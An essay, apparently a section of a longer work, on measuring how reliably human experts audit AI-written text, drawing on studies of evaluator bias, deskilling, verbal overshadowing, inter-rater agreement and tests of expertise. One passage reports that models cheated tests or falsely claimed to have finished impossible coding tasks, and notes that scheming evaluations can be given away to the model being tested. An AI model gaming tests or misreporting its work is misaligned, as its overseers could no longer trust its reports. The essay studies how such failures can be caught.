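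Some evidence suggests that surface features mislead people who judge AI text. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot wrote each answer. They tended to reward long answers and long lists of references, even when the references were irrelevant or the links didn't work. One prompt asked about changes in a UNESCO charter that doesn't exist. Google's Gemini correctly said the charter doesn't exist but then listed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators reported this.

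The evaluators' scores also didn't reliably reflect their reasons. Two evaluators complained that an answer about a train journey lacked a timetable, but one gave it the lowest score for relevance and the other a middling score. The third gave it full marks without comment.

This was a small study, and its evaluators were members of the research team who weren't experts in most of the topics. They also judged no human writing, so the study can't show that cues that work on human text fail on AI text. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) tested one surface feature, length, more directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, although the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

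*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that AI agents may make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers have never learned to look for them. For example, an agent testing whether another model is scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Training on human approval would make this problem worse, because it rewards mistakes that people miss. The paper also points out that some judgements, such as whether a picture contains a bus, are easy even though nobody can write down the rule. Tacit expertise can be excellent for these, but it can be useless where people's judgement is systematically flawed, such as in deciding what an experiment implies about a future AI system.

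The paper cites some evidence that current models produce misleading work. When developers set impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These results don't show that experts miss such behaviour, and the paper acknowledges that many such errors are currently easy to catch. Its claim that errors will become harder to spot is plausible, but it is a forecast.

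### Losing the skill

A reliable auditor may not stay reliable. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had begun using an AI system to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI system in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

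The most obvious explanation is that the doctors had come to depend on the AI system, but critics have proposed others. Venet Osmani, who researches medical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, had nearly doubled to 1,382. Doctors might have found fewer adenomas simply because they were tired or hurried. He also doubted that people with decades of experience would lose a basic skill in three months. The study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted the system, and even with AI help, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, less than they had found without it before. These facts make it hard to rule out other causes, such as workload or a change in the patients.

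The detection rate isn't a hit rate either, because nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas. The study is weak evidence that AI use causes skill loss, but it is still a good reason to check auditors for it.

The physician could also lose her skill if the AI system writes all the letters, because she stops writing them herself and may gradually forget what a good one sounds like. To detect this, the hospital could test her every few months, without aids, on letters already known to be good or faulty. If she does well on these but misses faults in her normal work, the problem is more likely inattention than lost skill. Kahneman and Klein note that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge.

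### Does it help to ask for reasons?

Several experiments suggest that putting a judgement into words can make it worse, so requiring the physician to explain each verdict, even to keep her careful, may make her verdicts less reliable.

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories*, showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some of them then described the robber's face, while the others did an unrelated task. Later, 38% of those who had described the face picked the robber out of a set of photographs, compared with 64% of the others.

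In *Registered Replication Report* (Alogna and colleagues, 2014), dozens of laboratories repeated this experiment. People who described the face straight after the video were only 4 percentage points less likely to pick the robber. The gap was 16 points when they described it 20 minutes later, just before seeing the photographs. The effect is real, but smaller than in the original study, and it depends heavily on timing.

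The robber's photograph was always present in those studies, so the people who described him might have identified him less often because they had become more cautious about picking anyone. Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes (2018), in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, also tested people on photographs that didn't include him. Describing the face after a delay reduced people's ability to tell the robber from other people, but describing it immediately did not.

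Reasons can distort preferences as well as memories. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked for *Consumer Reports*. The ratings of students who just tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking. Among students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, it was 0.11. Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people mention whatever is easiest to put into words, then adjust their opinion to fit. (You could object that students are entitled to disagree with experts about jam, but the drop still shows that giving reasons changed their ratings.)

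None of these participants were experts, and experts may be less vulnerable. *The Misremembrance of Wines Past* (Melcher and Schooler, 1996) tested how well people recognised a wine after describing it. Describing the wine impaired recognition in regular wine drinkers with no training, but not in trained experts, who had the vocabulary, or in people who rarely drank wine, who had little skill to lose. The physician resembles the untrained regular drinkers because she can recognise the fault but has no words for it.

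The reasons people give may also have little to do with their choice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by mentioning a detail, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. This is called choice blindness. The experiment shows that a fluent explanation isn't evidence that the speaker knows why she decided. However, choosing between two strangers' faces is a trivial decision, and a physician would probably notice if someone swapped Mrs Hale's letter for another.

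An audit still needs some reasons, because developers need them to fix faults and a doctor whose letter the auditor rejects should be able to challenge the decision. Expecting to justify a judgement can also improve it. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research and concluded that people think more self-critically if they know, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy and about how people reached their judgement. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it.

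The best compromise is probably to ask the expert for her verdict first and her reason afterwards. The hospital should treat the reason as a hypothesis. If she says that the letter makes the stay sound routine, an editor can rewrite that part and ask whether she still objects. If she does, her reason was wrong or incomplete, but her verdict may still be right.

An expert's track record can justify some decisions without any introspection on her part. If seven in ten of the letters she flags turn out to be misleading, her flag is a good reason to recheck a letter, but not a good enough reason to discipline whoever signed it.

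### Measuring an auditor

Seeded cases are the most direct test of an auditor, but a small set gives only a rough estimate of her accuracy. If the physician catches 16 of 20 faulty seeded letters, her true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. If she catches 80 of 100, the range is 71% to 87%. At five faulty letters a week added to her normal work, reaching 100 would take 20 weeks, and by then the developer may have released a new version of the system.

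The answer key is a bigger problem. If several physicians decide which seeded letters are misleading, and polished writing reassures all of them, the key will contain the same mistakes as her verdicts and she will get an excellent score. A better test of whether a letter misleads is to give it to family doctors, ask them how ill the patient was, and compare their answers with the chart. This is slow, but it measures what the hospital cares about and would give the physician the clear feedback she normally lacks. The hospital could tell her the results for half the seeded letters so that she can learn from them, and keep the other half secret to measure her performance.

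For questions where even experts can't establish the answer, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests using research problems that people have already solved but that the AI system hasn't seen. An auditor could judge the system's attempt before learning how the research turned out.

The selector can check how consistent she is with blind repeats, putting a letter back in the pile some weeks later without telling her. Suppose she misses 20% of faulty letters. If her misses are random, she will give two different verdicts on 32% of the faulty letters she sees twice, but if she always misses the same ones, she will never contradict herself. Rereading helps only with random misses, so she needs training or a colleague for the faults she consistently misses.

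Agreement between auditors is easy to measure and easy to misread. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of letters on which they agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each flagged as many letters as they actually did, but chose them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table compares two useless physicians with two who have the usual hit rate of 80% and false-alarm rate of 5% and make their mistakes independently.

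| The two auditors | Prevalence | Agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled, with independent mistakes | 50% | 79% | 0.58 |
| Skilled, with independent mistakes | 2% | 90% | 0.18 |
| Both flag every short letter and no others | Any | 100% | 1 |

The skilled pair look much worse when faults are rare, because most of their flags are then false alarms on different letters. The useless pair look perfect. Something like this happened when all three evaluators in the study by Oliveira and colleagues overlooked Gemini's list of changes. Disagreement is more informative, because if the question has a right answer, at least one of two people who disagree must be wrong.

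### Does she know something the data omit?

Even if the physician is less accurate than an AI auditor, she may still be worth consulting, because she might notice things that the AI auditor can't. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test for this. It needs three things for each case: the recorded data *X*, the expert's prediction *Ŷ* and the actual outcome *Y*. If the expert knows nothing useful beyond the data, then among cases with the same data her predictions should be unrelated to the outcomes. In symbols, the hypothesis to test is

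*Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*

The test works as follows:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded data are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the expert's mistakes.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions, then count the mistakes again.
4. Repeat the swapping many times, for instance 1,000.
5. If the real predictions almost always contain fewer mistakes than the swapped ones, the expert was using something that isn't in the data.

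Alur and colleagues applied this to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. The doctors had to decide which patients needed to be admitted. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score, makes a similar prediction from nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to return to hospital within that time.

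| Who to admit | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Share of patients needing admission who got it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Everyone with a score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Everyone with a score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

A simple cut-off on the score arguably did better than the doctors, as Meehl would have predicted. But the doctors knew something that the score didn't include. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical data, the doctors had admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two turned out to need admission. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of those 44 pairs, which would almost never happen by chance.

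The doctors' additional knowledge may not have been tacit. For example, the score leaves out whether a patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can find out by asking. The result means that no formula using only the score's nine facts could replace the doctors' knowledge, but a formula with more facts might. The doctors' decisions may also have influenced the outcomes used to judge them, because admitted patients can receive urgent treatment more easily than patients who have gone home. Alur and colleagues think this matters less here because a separate specialist usually decides on the treatment, but their method doesn't account for decisions that influence outcomes.

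In a later paper, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), Alur, Raghavan and Shah identified the cases where experts can add something to an algorithm's predictions. In one chest X-ray task, these were nearly 30% of the patients.

The same test could show whether the physician adds anything to a rubric. The hospital would pair letters that the rubric scored identically, where one letter in each pair is known to be misleading. Suppose that in seven of these pairs she flags exactly one letter, and each time it is the misleading one. If she knew nothing beyond the rubric, the chance of that would be 1 in 128. Pairing letters at random would work poorly because, with 2% of letters misleading, only about four pairs in 100 would contain one misleading letter and one sound one.

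If the expert fails the test, she may still be useful in other ways, such as deciding what belongs in the rubric. But it would be hard to justify paying her to read thousands of letters.

### What extra auditors add

A hospital could also ask several physicians to judge the same letter and average their judgements. Suppose each rates how misleading a letter is from 0 to 100. Each rating contains an error with variance *s*², and the errors of any two physicians have a correlation *r*. The error variance of the average of *n* ratings is

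(1/*n*²) [*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] = *s*² (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

The first term in the square brackets comes from each physician's own errors and the second from the errors they share. With five physicians and *r* = 0.3, averaging leaves 0.44*s*², or 44% of one physician's error variance. If their errors were independent, it would leave 20%.

| Physicians | Errors independent (*r* = 0) | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
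| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| 5 | 20% | 44% | 68% |
| 20 | 5% | 34% | 62% |

The error variance of the average rating never falls below *rs*², however many physicians take part. At *r* = 0.3, the first two or three physicians account for most of the reduction, so a hospital that could afford 20 would do better to look for people who make different mistakes. Adding a nurse and a family doctor would probably reduce the error more than adding two hospital physicians with the same training. Raters should record their ratings before discussing them, since discussion could make their errors more alike. Averaging also does not remove a bias that everyone shares, such as rating every polished letter ten points too low.

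The correlation has to be measured on seeded letters, where the correct answer is known. Two physicians' ratings will be correlated if both respond to real faults, so without a known answer, shared skill can't be distinguished from shared error. Several copies of one AI model are likely to have a high *r* because they share their training. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns about shared error in safety research, where ten papers that share a hidden assumption can look like ten independent pieces of evidence.

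Votes work in a similar way. Suppose three physicians with the usual hit and false-alarm rates read all 10,000 letters, and the hospital acts only on letters that at least two of them flag. If their mistakes are independent, the three physicians catch 179 of the 200 faulty letters, compared with 160 for one physician. False alarms fall from 490 to about 71.

The three could instead read different letters. In five hours each, they could together read 300 of the letters that the screen flagged, of which about 45 are faulty, and catch 36 of those. If all three read the same 100, only 15 are faulty, and they would catch about 13 by majority vote. Reading separately finds far more faults but raises about 13 false alarms instead of one. It is better when the hospital wants examples of an undefined fault, while shared reading is better when a wrong verdict on a single letter would have serious consequences.
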